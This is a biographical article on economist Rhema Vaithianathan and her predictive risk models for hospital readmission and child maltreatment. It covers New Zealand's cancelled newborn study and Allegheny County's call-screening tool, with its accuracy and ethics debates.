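# Rhema Vaithianathan: from health economist to director of the Centre for Social Data Analytics

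## Training and early career in health economics, 1988 to 2012

Rhema Vaithianathan is a New Zealand health economist who builds statistical models that use public agencies' existing records to estimate how likely a person is to come to harm. She directs the Centre for Social Data Analytics at Auckland University of Technology (AUT), and she led the team behind a risk score for reports of suspected child maltreatment in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, according to the University of Queensland's staff biography, *Professor Rhema Vaithianathan*. Opinions of her career differ over such scores. In 2015, AUT's *Economics professor disappointed by limited plans for child abuse prediction tool* reported her disappointment that New Zealand had only limited plans for her team's model of child abuse. The social work scholar Emily Keddell asked whether such modelling was "child abuse prevention or neo-liberal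 tool" in an article that the website Reimagining Social Work recommended.

For more than a decade before that, she studied how doctors and patients behave when somebody else pays the bill. She took a master's of commerce and a doctorate in economics at the University of Auckland, where the business school gave her its prize for the best doctoral dissertation. The Commonwealth Fund, an American health foundation, lists three early posts on *Insurance Coverage and Cost Growth*, its page about her later fellowship: policy analyst at the New Zealand Treasury, economic consultant to the country's Health Funding Authority, and research fellow at the Australian National University (ANU). The page doesn't date these posts, but her ANU discussion papers on private health insurance are from 2001 and 2002, and by January 2007 she was publishing from Auckland again.

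### Doctors, insurers and patients

Health spending was rising across the developed world in the 1990s, and governments were trying a series of measures to hold it down. Vaithianathan (2000) examined three of these measures in her doctoral thesis, which she wrote under John Small. The university's citation dates the thesis to 1999. She asked whether doctors, patients and hospitals would respond to each measure as its designers hoped.

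She began by studying coinsurance, under which insured patients pay a share of every bill and so have some reason to limit their spending. A patient who pays a tenth of the bill pays only one dollar of a ten-dollar increase, so a doctor who can set different prices for different patients will charge that patient more. The doctor then captures part of the gain that insurance creates, coinsurance does less to restrain spending, and in equilibrium some people stay uninsured. In Vaithianathan's model, if doctors and insurers contract directly, as they do in managed care, both earn more and everyone buys insurance again.

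The second device was fundholding, which gives the doctor the budget for treatment and so encourages the doctor to reserve expensive treatment for severely ill patients. The thesis, *Economic Incentives and Clinical Decisions*, shows how a private bargain between doctor and patient can undermine the scheme. The payer can make the bargain unprofitable by strengthening the doctor's incentive to save, but may then have to pay the doctor more than the minimum he or she would accept for the job. The payer could instead combine partial fundholding with an extra payment from the patient.

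The last part dealt with New Zealand's 1993 health reforms, which separated the funding of care from its provision in order to imitate a competitive market. Vaithianathan argued that the reformers had neglected the problem of who knows what inside a hospital when they remade hospitals as copies of private firms. She also doubted the standard claim that more competition would increase innovation.

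Judging by their titles in RePEc's publication list, *Rhema Vaithianathan*, two of her articles in the *Journal of Health Economics* seem to have grown out of this work. "Supply-side cost sharing when patients and doctors collude" (2003) matches the part on fundholding, and "Health insurance and imperfect competition in the health care market" (2006) matches the part on coinsurance. EconPapers' *Details about Rhema Vaithianathan* lists 5 citations for the 2003 article and 30 for the 2006 article.

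### The missing children of the Chinese famine

The most cited work on that list, with 77 citations, is about China's famine of 1959 to 1961 rather than insurance. The famine killed an estimated 20 to 30 million people, yet adults who had lived through it as small children were about as tall as people born in other years. The survivors may have caught up once food returned, or hunger may have stunted them without lowering the average height because the shorter children had died.

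Gørgens, Meng and Vaithianathan (2007), in *Stunting and Selection Effects of Famine*, separated the two explanations by measuring the survivors' own children. The idea is simple enough to put in symbols. Let S be the extra height that survivors had in their genes, compared with a control group, and D the height that hunger cost them. The survivors then differ from the control group by S − D, which may be close to zero even if both numbers are large. Their children inherit the genes and not the stunting. Where both parents survived the famine, the children therefore differ from the control group's children by S alone, and subtracting the parents' gap from the children's gap leaves D. (The full model also allows for age, sex and the living conditions that a family shares.)

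The team estimated that people who went through the famine before the age of five grew up 1 to 2 centimetres shorter than they would otherwise have been. This estimate assumes that a parent's hunger in childhood has no direct effect on the height of the next generation. If stunted mothers had smaller children for that reason, the method would understate the damage. The final version, which Gorgens, Meng and Vaithianathan published in the *Journal of Development Economics* in 2012, also found that taller children had been more likely to survive. They warned other economists, who often use average height as a measure of living standards, that it can mislead because it covers only survivors.

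### Harvard and Geraint Lewis

In 2007–08 Vaithianathan, by then a senior lecturer, held a Commonwealth Fund Harkness Fellowship in the Department of Health Care Policy at Harvard Medical School, with Mike Chernew as her mentor. Still working on insurance, she set out to estimate how much expanding coverage speeds up the growth of health costs, and whether the effect depends on the newly insured getting public or private cover. She used a national survey of American medical spending from 1996 to 2005. Auckland made her an associate professor in 2009. The Fund dates her directorship of the university's Centre for Applied Research in Economics to 2013, but she signed a report as its director in September 2012.

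Vaithianathan turned to prediction with Geraint Lewis, a British public health physician and, as the Commonwealth Fund notes, another former Harkness Fellow. The two were publishing together by 2008, at first on how to run England's National Health Service (NHS). In October 2009 they and two Auckland colleagues submitted a review, *Predictive risk modelling in health* (Panattoni, Vaithianathan and colleagues, 2011), in which they argued for bringing this newer kind of tool to New Zealand. They described how the NHS and the American health care provider Kaiser Permanente were estimating each patient's chance of an emergency hospital stay so that they could offer help before it happened. They also pointed out that New Zealand was already collecting the data it would need.

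### How a hospital readmission model works

Those data are administrative data, the records an agency keeps in the course of its work. Here they include the age, diagnosis and length of stay that a hospital enters for every admission. A predictive risk model uses patterns in past records to estimate how likely a person is to have a stated outcome. Some models also need linked data, in which analysts have joined records about the same person from several agencies or services. One of the English tools combined hospital records with those of family doctors.

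In *A Model for Predicting Readmission Risk in New Zealand*, Vaithianathan, Jiang and Ashton (2012) avoided data linkage so that a health board's own analysts could easily run the model. They used records of 134,262 adults with unplanned hospital admissions at the Waitemata District Health Board in Auckland to predict who would be readmitted within twelve months. On a random half of the patients, they fitted a logistic regression, a formula that gives each characteristic a weight and converts the weighted sum into a probability. They kept the 41 most powerful variables and tested the formula on the other half.

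The model reached an AUC, or area under the curve, of 71.2%. This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who returns to hospital has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. In an invented example, seven patients leave hospital. The three who later return had scores of 80, 60 and 30, and the four who stay well had scores of 70, 40, 20 and 10. Pairing each patient who returned with each who did not makes twelve pairs. The patient with 80 outranks all four of the others, the patient with 60 outranks three and the patient with 30 outranks two, so the model ranks nine of the twelve pairs correctly and its AUC is 75%. Guessing would give 50%. The abstract of the Waitemata paper misstates the measure, describing a patient who will return as "71.2% more likely" to get the higher score, but the body of the paper correctly gives 71.2% as the probability itself.

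A model can have a good AUC even if most of the people it picks out will not have the outcome, and the rarer the outcome, the more false alarms there are at the same AUC. If the hospital in the invented example offers help to everyone who scores above 65, it picks two patients, one rightly and one wrongly. If there were ten times as many patients who stay well, with the same spread of scores, the AUC would still be 75%, but the hospital would pick eleven patients and be right about one.

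It helped that readmission is common. About three in ten of the Waitemata patients returned within the year. Even so, the results for the test half show that the choice of cut-off greatly affected which patients the model would identify.

| Risk score cut-off | Patients flagged | Share of flagged patients who returned | Share of all returning patients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 2,403 | 73.4% | 8.8% |
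| 80 | 1,268 | 78.1% | 4.9% |
| 90 | 526 | 83.5% | 2.2% |
| 99 | 96 | 91.7% | 0.4% |

At a cut-off of 70, the model was right about nearly three in four of the patients it flagged, but it missed more than nine in ten of those who would return to hospital. A lower cut-off catches more of them but makes more errors. The team compared the model with a neighbouring health board's existing rule, which picked patients who had at least two admissions and five days in hospital over the past year. That rule flagged 15,629 people in the full sample, of whom 58% returned. Among the 15,629 patients the model scored highest, 63% returned, or 721 more people. This was a modest gain over a rule simple enough to apply by hand. The team left a comparison with doctors' judgement for later research.

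They did attempt a business case, for a programme they assumed would cost $500 a patient and prevent a tenth of readmissions. Offering it to the 1,268 patients with a risk score above 80 would cost $634,000 and avoid about 490 hospital stays at $4,756 each, a net saving of nearly $1.7 million. (They described this group as the 20% at highest risk, but 80 is a score, and the group makes up less than 2% of the test half.) The assumed reduction in readmissions did not come from an actual programme. An old objection to such estimates is that a hospital saves little from an empty bed unless it can close a ward and cut staff. Vaithianathan and her co-authors called that argument "somewhat specious", because a hospital does save the average cost if enough stays are avoided. That is a fair point, but they did not show that a few hundred stays would be enough.

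### Virtual wards and "triple fail" events

With Lewis, she also studied virtual wards, one way of acting on a risk score to prevent hospital admissions. A virtual ward gives people at high risk of a hospital stay the attention of a team from several professions, as a hospital ward would, but without the bed. The Commonwealth Fund's list of her publications includes three papers with Lewis on the subject. The 2011 paper is a plan for testing whether virtual wards reduce unplanned admissions, and at what cost, by comparing their patients with similar people outside them. The 2012 paper compares British, American and Canadian versions, and the 2013 paper presents lessons from three English sites.

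The two of them set out the general theory in the journal *Health Affairs* in April 2013. American reformers had been urging health systems to pursue a "Triple Aim" of better care for patients, a healthier population and lower costs. In *How Health Systems Could Avert 'Triple Fail' Events That Are Harmful*, Lewis, Kirkham and colleagues (2013) looked for events that fail on all three counts, such as an unplanned readmission or an operation on the wrong part of the body. They argued that a health system should predict who is at risk of such an event and then estimate who would respond to help. They called the second step "impactibility" modelling, and warned that a programme would probably widen health gaps between groups if it passed over people who seemed unlikely to respond, such as those with mental illness or poor command of the language.

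Because scoring a whole population amounts to screening it, they also adapted the conditions for medical screening that the World Health Organization had published in 1968. Under the adapted conditions, an intervention should exist that can reduce the risk, and the model should be accurate enough and acceptable to the general population. There should be an agreed policy on who is offered help, and an ethics committee should approve the algorithm before anyone uses it.

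The paper lists the intentional injury or maltreatment of a child as an example of a triple fail event, alongside readmission and wrong-site surgery. The example fits badly, because Vaithianathan and her co-authors define a triple fail event as one that arises from the process of health care, and child abuse mostly does not. But it shows that they themselves connected work on hospitals to child welfare. They wrote that a model could be built for any triple fail event recorded in routine data, and gave as an example the child maltreatment model that her own team had completed in September 2012.

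The hospital work may have led her to the child model, but this is an inference. The dates fit, and Nan Jiang, her co-author on the Waitemata paper, also appears on the project team in *Vulnerable Children* (Vaithianathan, Maloney and colleagues, 2012). *Governing by Algorithm* (2022), a case study from the Australia and New Zealand School of Government (ANZSOG), instead begins with Emily Putnam-Hornstein's work in California, which used a handful of variables to predict which children were at risk. Putnam-Hornstein also joined the New Zealand project, so both accounts may be true. Vaithianathan told the *New Zealand Herald* in an October 2012 interview that the method was about as accurate at predicting child abuse as a mammogram is at detecting breast cancer, in a passage reproduced in Kiwiblog's *Forecasting vulnerable children* (2012).

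## The New Zealand child maltreatment model and why it was stopped

In 2011 New Zealand's National Party government published a Green Paper, a public discussion document, on protecting vulnerable children. Prime Minister John Key complained in the preface that despite hundreds of millions of dollars in extra spending, "public services have too often failed the children who need them most". According to ANZSOG, the government counted 15% of the country's children, about 163,000, as vulnerable. It thought agencies wasted money on false alarms, knew too little about each other's work with the same family and usually arrived too late.

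A model that ranked children by risk soon after birth might help with all of this. MSD ran the benefit system and oversaw Child, Youth and Family, then the child protection service, so it held the records such a model would need. It commissioned Vaithianathan's team at the University of Auckland to test whether those records could predict maltreatment, and the team reported in September 2012.

A month later the government published its firm plans in a White Paper. It called the team's first results "highly encouraging", according to the New Zealand Family Violence Clearinghouse's *MSD trials Predictive Risk Modelling* (2015), and said no other jurisdiction was using an automated model for this purpose. It promised to develop and trial one, subject to a feasibility study. The target group had also shrunk. In *Is big data really able to predict child abuse?*, the journalist Gordon Campbell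 wrote that a planned database, the Vulnerable Kids Information System, would hold some 20,000 to 30,000 families.

### How the team built the model

MSD gave the researchers linked benefit and child protection records, with identifying details removed. The data covered children born between January 2003 and June 2006 whose families had started a period on a main welfare benefit before the child turned two. The team called each period a "spell". A new spell also began if the family changed to another type of benefit or a caregiver joined or left. The data included 103,397 spells for 57,986 children.

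The model scored spells rather than children so that a child's risk could change over time. For example, if a mother's new partner had a history of neglecting children, her child's score would go up when the partner joined the benefit. The model predicted substantiated maltreatment by age five, meaning that a social worker had investigated and recorded a finding of neglect or of emotional, physical or sexual abuse.

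From the records, Vaithianathan and colleagues built 224 variables that might predict this outcome. Nearly 45% described the main caregiver, 37% the caregiver's partner, if there was one, and the rest the child. The variables included the caregiver's age, time spent on unemployment benefit, the partner's criminal record and earlier findings of abuse in the family. The team left out ethnicity because it was worried about stereotyping, and reported that including it would have made very little difference to the model's performance.

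The team used a random 70% of the data to fit a probit regression, which is closely related to the logistic regression in the Waitemata hospital study. The software started with all 224 variables and discarded those that added too little, which left 132. The 2012 report gives the p-value threshold for discarding a variable as 0.02, but this is probably an error, because the later journal article gives 0.20 and explains why the team chose such a lenient value. The weights on the remaining variables don't show what causes maltreatment, because the software kept any variable that helped to separate high-risk spells from low-risk ones, whatever the reason.

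On the remaining 30% of the data, the model reached an AUC of 76%, which the team described as "fair, approaching good". Separate models for each type of harm had an AUC of 79% for neglect but only 68% for physical or sexual abuse. Only 1.7% of the children on benefits had findings of physical or sexual abuse, compared with 9.4% for emotional abuse. The public argument was mostly about violence to small children, the kind of maltreatment that the models predicted least well.

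The team could score only families who received benefits. These families had about a third of all young children, but 83% of those with a maltreatment finding by age five.

### How often the highest scores were right

Vaithianathan, Maloney and colleagues published the results in 2013 as *Children in the Public Benefit System at Risk of Maltreatment*, in the *American Journal of Preventive Medicine*. In the highest-scoring tenth, 47.8% of children had a substantiated finding of maltreatment by the age of five, compared with 1.7% in the lowest tenth. The team calculated this from the full sample, including the data used to fit the model, so the 47.8% figure may slightly overstate the model's accuracy. But some of the other children in the top tenth may have suffered maltreatment that no agency found.

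The 2012 report estimates what this would mean in a single year if the government offered help to every family above a cut-off.

| Children offered help | Number a year | Later finding by age five | No finding by age five | Share of all New Zealand children with a finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top tenth of scores | 1,425 | 681 | 744 | 21% |
| Top two tenths | 3,284 | 1,211 | 2,073 | 37% |
| Top three tenths | 5,398 | 1,624 | 3,773 | 49% |

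If only the narrowest group gets an offer, nearly four in five of the children who later have a finding of maltreatment are missed. Extending the offer to the widest group reaches half of these children, but seven in ten offers go to families with no later finding. Campbell singled out the middle row, in which 63% of the children are false positives, and warned of "unjustified interventions".

The harm a false positive does depends on how an agency uses the score. The team had in mind voluntary services such as the Nurse Family Partnership, in which a nurse visits a low-income first-time mother from pregnancy until the child is two. Offering a nurse to a family that doesn't need one does much less harm than investigating that family, though the offer could still stigmatise them.

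The team also used the nurse programme for what it called a "back of the envelope" business case. It assumed that half of the families in the top tenth would accept, at $8,210 per child, and that visits would cut maltreatment findings by 46%, as an overseas study had found. Without the programme, 341 of the 712 children in those families would have a finding. A 46% cut would prevent 157 of these findings, but the team mistook 157 for the number that would remain and calculated that the programme would prevent 184, at $32,000 each. The correct cost is about $37,000 per finding prevented. The report's figure for the top two tenths, $48,000, doesn't have this error.

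### The ethical review

The team had asked for a full ethical evaluation before anyone used the model. MSD contracted Tim Dare, a philosopher at the University of Auckland, to write it. Dare (2013) concluded in *Predictive Risk Modelling and Child Maltreatment* that the model was ethically justified if the government addressed 17 recommendations.

Social workers already make predictions about families and get some of them wrong, so he asked how the model's benefits and drawbacks compared with those of the alternatives. He didn't think an appeal to rights could settle the matter, because a parent's right to privacy can conflict with a child's right to protection. He therefore tried to weigh the competing interests.

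Several of Dare's recommendations were meant to make mistakes less harmful. Families should be free to refuse help, and only senior, trained staff should see the scores. Training should stress that people with high scores had done nothing wrong and that most of them never would. He also wanted the existing ways of referring a child to stay in place, since the model would miss many children. He did not assess the statistics.

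The 2012 report lists Dare as the project team's member for ethics, and Vaithianathan wrote a separate review of the ethical issues for Māori with five others. But MSD sent both reviews to outside experts for comment.

Meanwhile MSD's own analysts had extended the work to all newborns in *The feasibility of using predictive risk modelling to identify new-born children* (2014). MSD estimated that about four in ten babies with scores in the top 5% would have a substantiated finding by age ten.

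### The proposed observational study

Testing a model on old records leaves some practical questions open, such as whether the data would arrive in time to be useful and whether midwives and doctors already know about the families with the highest scores. In November 2014 officials sent Anne Tolley, who had just become Minister for Social Development, a briefing with a plan to answer these questions.

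According to the Ministry of Social Development's question-and-answer page *Predictive Modelling*, a working group from several agencies had advised against using the model to seek out families whom nobody had reported. The local Children's Teams that would receive these families were new and might not have the capacity to help, and nobody yet knew whether their help worked. In the meantime, the group proposed a two-year study of early identification, alongside a pilot that used risk scores to help triage reports that had already come in.

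In the study, MSD would have scored all of the roughly 60,000 children born in 2015, then checked agency records for maltreatment findings. The study would not have changed the services families received. An independent board would have monitored safety and could have required action in cases of very high risk. The plan's oversight board, which included chief executives and the Children's Commissioner, had told officials to prepare for the study but had not approved it and had concerns about its ethics.

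The briefing said that officials would calculate scores at birth and then have the children's outcomes "observed". Tolley took this to mean that they would withhold help from children in danger to see whether the predictions came true. "Not on my watch!" she wrote on the briefing. "These are children, not lab rats." She ordered the work to stop, and MSD withdrew its application to an ethics committee before the committee considered it. According to ANZSOG, she also stopped the triage pilot, but according to MSD, the decision to continue testing the model in triage was made in December 2014.

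### Vaithianathan's frustration and the public row

The annotation did not become public for eight months. During that time, on 12 May 2015, RNZ's *MSD urged to adopt predictive tool to identify at risk children* (2015) reported a complaint from Vaithianathan, who had moved to AUT in 2013, that MSD had decided against using the model as intended. Dorothy Adams of MSD replied in the same programme that "we don't feel we are ready for that". She said the ministry first had to understand how frontline staff would use the information. Vaithianathan said she was "just frustrated", because everybody knew that risks build up around a child and that working with a family early does more good.

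In the AUT statement two days later, she compared the tool to walking through a maternity ward and picking out the one child in five who was ten times as likely as the others to be maltreated. The figures in the 2012 report roughly support that ratio. The 18% of New Zealand children in the top six tenths of the scores accounted for 71% of all findings, so they were about eleven times as likely as other children to have one. But the same figures imply that only about one in five children in that group had a finding.

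The annotated briefing became public in late July 2015. According to ANZSOG, Tolley arranged the release herself so that the document would not "go underground". She told reporters that she had been shocked, and in Newstalk ZB's *Tolley puts a stop to child abuse study* she suggested that passionate officials "just got carried away". The opposition accepted her description of the study and used it against the government. In *Bennett's legacy a test for Tolley* (2015), Jacinda Ardern, then the Labour Party's spokesperson for children, blamed the previous minister, Paula Bennett, for approving an experiment that left high-risk newborns without help.

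The Children's Commissioner, Russell Wills, thought the intentions were good but understood the proposal as Tolley did, and said that "no ethics committee in New Zealand is going to wear that". UNICEF New Zealand urged caution and a thorough examination of the ethical and human rights issues, but did not call for an end to the work. It reminded the government that social and economic measures could also make children safer.

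The Ministry of Social Development answered in *Vulnerable Children Predictive Modelling* that the study "would not have displaced standard response". Child, Youth and Family and the police would have acted on every report about a child, as before. In a newspaper column on 3 August, Dare also argued that the study posed no risk to the children because it involved no intervention, and wrote that "science collided with politics, and politics won". He admitted that researchers could not have asked every family for consent, and that an ethics committee might have turned the study down. He complained that a remark in a margin had replaced that review.

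Dare and MSD were right that nobody had proposed to take help away from a child. But according to MSD's own summary of her objection, which is more careful than her note, Tolley was worried about producing risk scores in real time and then doing nothing beyond the usual. Dare's reply doesn't really address this. A test on old records raises no such problem, because it is too late to help those children at that age, but the new study would have given officials a current list of babies they had some reason to think were in danger. Vaithianathan and her co-authors had raised the issue themselves in 2013, when they asked whether an agency that calculates a score is then obliged to act on it. The safety board was only a partial answer, because it would have covered only the most extreme cases, and acting on many more would have spoiled the test.

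### Social licence

Years later, Tolley and Brendan Boyle, MSD's former chief executive, told ANZSOG's case writers that the problem went deeper than one badly worded proposal. Tolley saw the model as the work of bureaucrats and academics with little sense of what happened on the ground. She represented a large rural electorate and said she could already name the ten families there who most needed MSD's attention. She also couldn't picture the next step, when an official would knock on a family's door and tell them they had "a propensity for violence".

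She also doubted that the model had social licence, which means public acceptance in addition to legal permission. Even when her party left office, she said, "I don't know that we necessarily had the social licence agreed." MSD had tried to secure it by commissioning several ethical reviews and consulting a Māori reference group, two ethics committees and the Privacy Commissioner's office. But the people it consulted were mostly experts and officials, and the wider public heard about the study through the words "lab rats".

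Boyle drew a similar lesson, saying "you can't just superimpose something cutting edge like this" on established practice in so sensitive an area. He recalled that social workers had little interest in a "background risk indicator" but listened once his team talked about sharing out scarce services instead. He wanted agencies to consult the public early, but only once they had something definite to show. He also thought a minister's confidence needed to be built gradually. The November 2014 briefing was the first official advice Tolley received in the job.

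It is hard to say whether better preparation would have saved the model. MSD was already using a risk score to decide which school leavers to encourage into a youth programme, so New Zealand did accept some predictive scoring. But a score that marks a newborn's parents as likely abusers is much harder to accept, and Tolley's doubts about knocking on families' doors would have applied even if the model had been well explained.

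### New Zealand since 2015

Work on scoring reported children continued for a while after New Zealand dropped the plan to score newborns, although ANZSOG's case ends with the death of the algorithm there. In 2016 MSD ran a trial at the child protection contact centre to see whether a statistical risk score could help social workers decide how to respond to a report. It planned to give two groups of social workers the same historical cases, with scores and training for only one group, and to compare their decisions with those of an expert panel. In *Enhancing intake decision-making for social workers* (2017), Oranga Tamariki, the ministry that replaced Child, Youth and Family, reported that such a model "has the potential to improve" these decisions.

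Some New Zealanders still regret the cancellation. Eric Crampton, chief economist at the think tank The New Zealand Initiative, blamed the country's centralised government in a 2023 column, *The stakes are too high for this much stupidity*. He wrote that under such a system "a single bad Ministerial decision" can do harm for a very long time, and added that the Labour government after 2017 had been even less interested in such methods.

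Oranga Tamariki has since built a predictive model for a different purpose. According to its *Measuring case complexity* (2025), the model estimates how complex social workers would rate their cases, so that managers can see where workloads are becoming unmanageable. The model's accuracy is limited, so the agency advises using it only for whole sites, regions or the country.

In March 2026, *Child protection workers are under pressure in NZ. Can predictive modelling help?* (Information for Practice, 2026) linked to an article in The Conversation that reopened the question of using predictive tools more actively. There is little sign that the government intends to do so. In June 2026, Oranga Tamariki (2026) answered an official information request by listing the AI systems it was using or introducing: office assistants, security software, a coding tool, a tool for tagging PDFs and a chatbot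 that finds policy guidance for staff. None of them scores children for risk, though the agency said it was also looking into other AI projects for the coming year.

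## The Centre for Social Data Analytics, its tools and its people

When Anne Tolley stopped the New Zealand study of newborns in late 2014, Vaithianathan already had a contract to build a risk model in the United States. She had moved to AUT as a professor in 2013. In 2014 Allegheny County, which has 1.2 million people and includes Pittsburgh, invited proposals for predictive tools in its human services. The county's *Award Details* lists 16 proposals and a nine-month contract worth $500,000, dated 1 September 2014.

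According to the Irish Examiner's *Can an algorithm tell when kids are in danger?*, Allegheny County brought in Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein after the deaths of several children whose families call screeners had decided not to investigate. The two researchers first looked at how the county handled maltreatment reports in general and later settled on call screening. That choice made their tool easier to defend than the New Zealand plan, which would have scored babies nobody had reported. In Allegheny, someone had already reported the family, and staff had to decide how to respond with or without a score.

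### The founding of the centre

AUT launched the Centre for Social Data Analytics (CSDA) in March 2016, with Vaithianathan and Tim Maloney as co-directors. Maloney, an economist, had worked with her on the New Zealand model and was on the team that won the Allegheny contract. Bill English, the deputy prime minister in the government that had stopped the newborn study, spoke at the launch and praised the university for supporting "the public good". In AUT's *New research centre focused on data for decision-making* (2016), Vaithianathan said she wanted agencies to bring the centre "the things that no one's managed to solve".

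Some documents date the centre's work to before it existed. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the county's web page about its risk score, describes Vaithianathan as the centre's co-director in its account of the 2014 award. The Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Using Predictive Risk Modeling to Prioritize Services for People Experiencing Homelessness* (2020) dates the partnership between the county and the centre to 2014. These documents probably use the later name for the group of AUT researchers who won the contract. The researchers brought the Allegheny work into the centre, and AUT listed it among the centre's first projects.

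Some of the centre's research examined the limits of risk scores. Maloney, Vaithianathan and two colleagues used Growing Up in New Zealand, a long-term study of children, to find out why some children do well despite a high predicted risk of adversity. They found 56 factors that seemed to protect these children, including a good relationship between mother and partner, according to the centre's *Our publications*. Vaithianathan also continued to work outside child protection. She led the Singapore Life Panel, a survey of older Singaporeans, and co-wrote a study that found 565 trainee doctors in England spent a quarter of their working time on paperwork or on clinical tasks away from patients.

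Maloney stepped down as co-director in July 2019, but he and Vaithianathan published together until at least 2021. The Centre for Social Data Analytics' *CSDA news* dates a partnership with the University of Queensland's Institute for Social Science Research to January 2020. By February 2021 the institute was hosting a second CSDA site, according to AUT's *Using data to create social equity* (2021). The centre was then trying to get its tools to more agencies. It had appointed a deputy director, Nina Anchugina, and a business development manager, and was working with the American research company Mathematica.

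The centre now looks smaller. Its *About us* page lists four people: Vaithianathan as director, a manager for contracts and operations, a software engineer and a data scientist. The page gives only an Auckland address. The centre has also moved within the university, from the Faculty of Business, Economics and Law to the School of Social Sciences and Humanities.

### Emily Putnam-Hornstein and other collaborators

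Putnam-Hornstein is Vaithianathan's longest-standing American collaborator. She joined the New Zealand project in 2012, having worked on prediction in California. She brought knowledge of American child protection records and a base at the Children's Data Network, a University of Southern California group that links and analyses agencies' data. She co-wrote the 2013 article on the New Zealand model and was a member of the Allegheny team. From 2016 to 2018 she and Vaithianathan tested a model for California, which had no equivalent of Allegheny's linked data, to find out whether child protection records alone would be enough. By 2022 Putnam-Hornstein had moved to the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. Their latest joint article, written with the economist Katherine Rittenhouse, is *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (2026).

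The California model predicted foster care placement better than the questionnaire that the state's social workers already used. In a review of the research, Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) reported that 74.9% of the children whom the model rated in the top 7% for risk went into foster care, compared with 50.3% of an equally large group that the questionnaire rated highest. California still gave up its plans for a statewide tool. *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2024), an earlier version of the Rittenhouse article, attributes this partly to worries about racial equity.

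Erin Dalton directs Allegheny County's Department of Human Services, which has adopted more of Vaithianathan's tools than any other agency. She and Vaithianathan have presented the work to other governments, and in 2021 they and three colleagues published an article on why the county's first tool succeeded. They gave some of the credit to the agency's leadership and sense of ownership, so Dalton was partly assessing her own contribution.

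Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician then at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, led a 2018 study of the Allegheny model that won a best paper award at a conference on fairness in algorithms. The study also exposed an error in the model's published accuracy. The developers had made sure that no child was in both the data used to build the model and the data used to test it, but they had allowed siblings to be split between the two. Siblings share much of their family's history, which made the test too easy and inflated the team's reported AUC of 77% to 78%. The error did not affect the model's scores.

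Diana Benavides-Prado did much of the technical work on the later tools as a researcher at CSDA. She helped write the methods reports for the second Allegheny model and for a model that scores newborns, and she led development of the Los Angeles model. Her own research is on machine learning systems that learn one task after another and reuse what they have learned.

### How the Allegheny tool works

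The process begins when somebody, often a teacher or a doctor, reports a concern about a child. Pennsylvania's staff first sort the reports. If a report alleges abuse as state law defines it, the county has to investigate, whatever the tool's score. The tool matters only for the other reports, which the county may investigate or dismiss. These make up most of the total and are mostly about neglect. The county's staff make more than 80 screening decisions a day.

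A call screener records the allegation, checks the details with the person who made the report and adds anyone else who lives in the household. The screener then looks these people up in the county's Data Warehouse, which holds linked data from child protection, the jail, juvenile probation, mental health services and other agencies. Staff could see these records before the tool existed, but they rarely had time to read them all, and nobody had told them how much weight to give each fact.

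The screener then runs the tool. For each child in the report, a predictive risk model estimates the chance that a court will order the child's removal from home within two years if the county investigates. The tool converts this estimate into a score from 1 to 20, with each score covering 5% of the children's records. A score of 20 means that the child is in the 5% with the highest estimated risk, but it doesn't mean that removal is likely.

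Each report gets the score of its highest-scoring child, so high scores are more common among reports than among children. Scores of 18 to 20 make up 15% of the children's records, but in 2019 the county's rule for high-risk reports, which starts at a score of 18, applied to 24% of reports.

Usually the screener sees the number on a coloured bar that runs from green to red, considers it along with the allegation and recommends whether to investigate. A supervisor then approves or changes the recommendation. If the score is 18 or more and there is a child of about 16 or under, the screener sees the words "High-Risk Protocol" instead of a number, and the software selects an investigation by default. The supervisor can still dismiss the report but must give a written reason. For low scores in households without young children, the default is to dismiss.

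The investigator who visits the family never sees the score. Otherwise, a high score could make the investigator more suspicious and so help cause the removal it predicted. Hiding the score doesn't fully solve this problem, because the score still affects which families get a visit, and a visit makes removal more likely.

The county's web page loosely describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm", but the model estimates the likelihood of removal from home, which officials and a judge decide. Some children suffer harm and stay at home, and a court may remove others who would have been safe. In *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, their 2019 report on the second version of the model, Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues accepted that this was a valid concern and checked the scores against hospital records of injuries.

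### Changes between versions

Call screeners used Version 1 from August 2016 to November 2018. It contained two models, one that predicted removal and one that predicted whether somebody would report the child again within two years if the county dismissed the first report. The screener saw only the highest score that either model gave to any child. In an example from Vaithianathan and colleagues, the older of two children in a family scores 12 for removal and 15 for another report, and the younger scores 7 and 11, so the screener sees 15.

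Version 2, which the county introduced in December 2018, predicted only removal. With the same scores for removal, the family in the example would get a 12. The team dropped the model that predicted more reports because repeated reports were a poor sign of serious abuse. In a custody dispute, for example, one parent may report the other again and again. Reporting was also the stage with the largest racial imbalance, so the model gave too much weight to Black families.

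Version 2 also used different records to calculate the score. It added birth records and the allegation itself, which Version 1 had left out even though screeners relied on it heavily. The team dropped public benefits and most details of mental health treatment because the agencies had changed how they recorded this information, so new records no longer matched the old ones the model had been trained on.

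For Version 2 the team replaced ordinary logistic regression with LASSO, a form of regression that shrinks the weights of less useful variables and sets many of them to zero. LASSO kept 126 of the 451 possible variables. The team fitted the model to 32,224 records of children whose cases the county had investigated and tested it on 13,577 others, this time keeping all the children in a report in the same set. The AUC was 76%, slightly below the figure first published for Version 1, but that figure was inflated, so the difference does not show that the model got worse. The team also tried more complex methods, such as random forests, which combine the results of hundreds of decision trees. In choosing LASSO it considered both accuracy and how easily the county could check and maintain the model.

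A third version followed. The 2024 review includes Version 3 scores for reports from July 2019 onwards, but screeners may first have seen these scores later, because researchers have also calculated scores for old reports. In 2019 the county's default was to dismiss a report if its score was 10 or less and every child was at least 12, which covered only 4% of reports. By April 2024 the county had relaxed this rule to include scores of up to 12 and children as young as seven. This policy change let the score influence more decisions without any change to the model.

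The county still describes the tool as in use.

### Tools for other places and purposes

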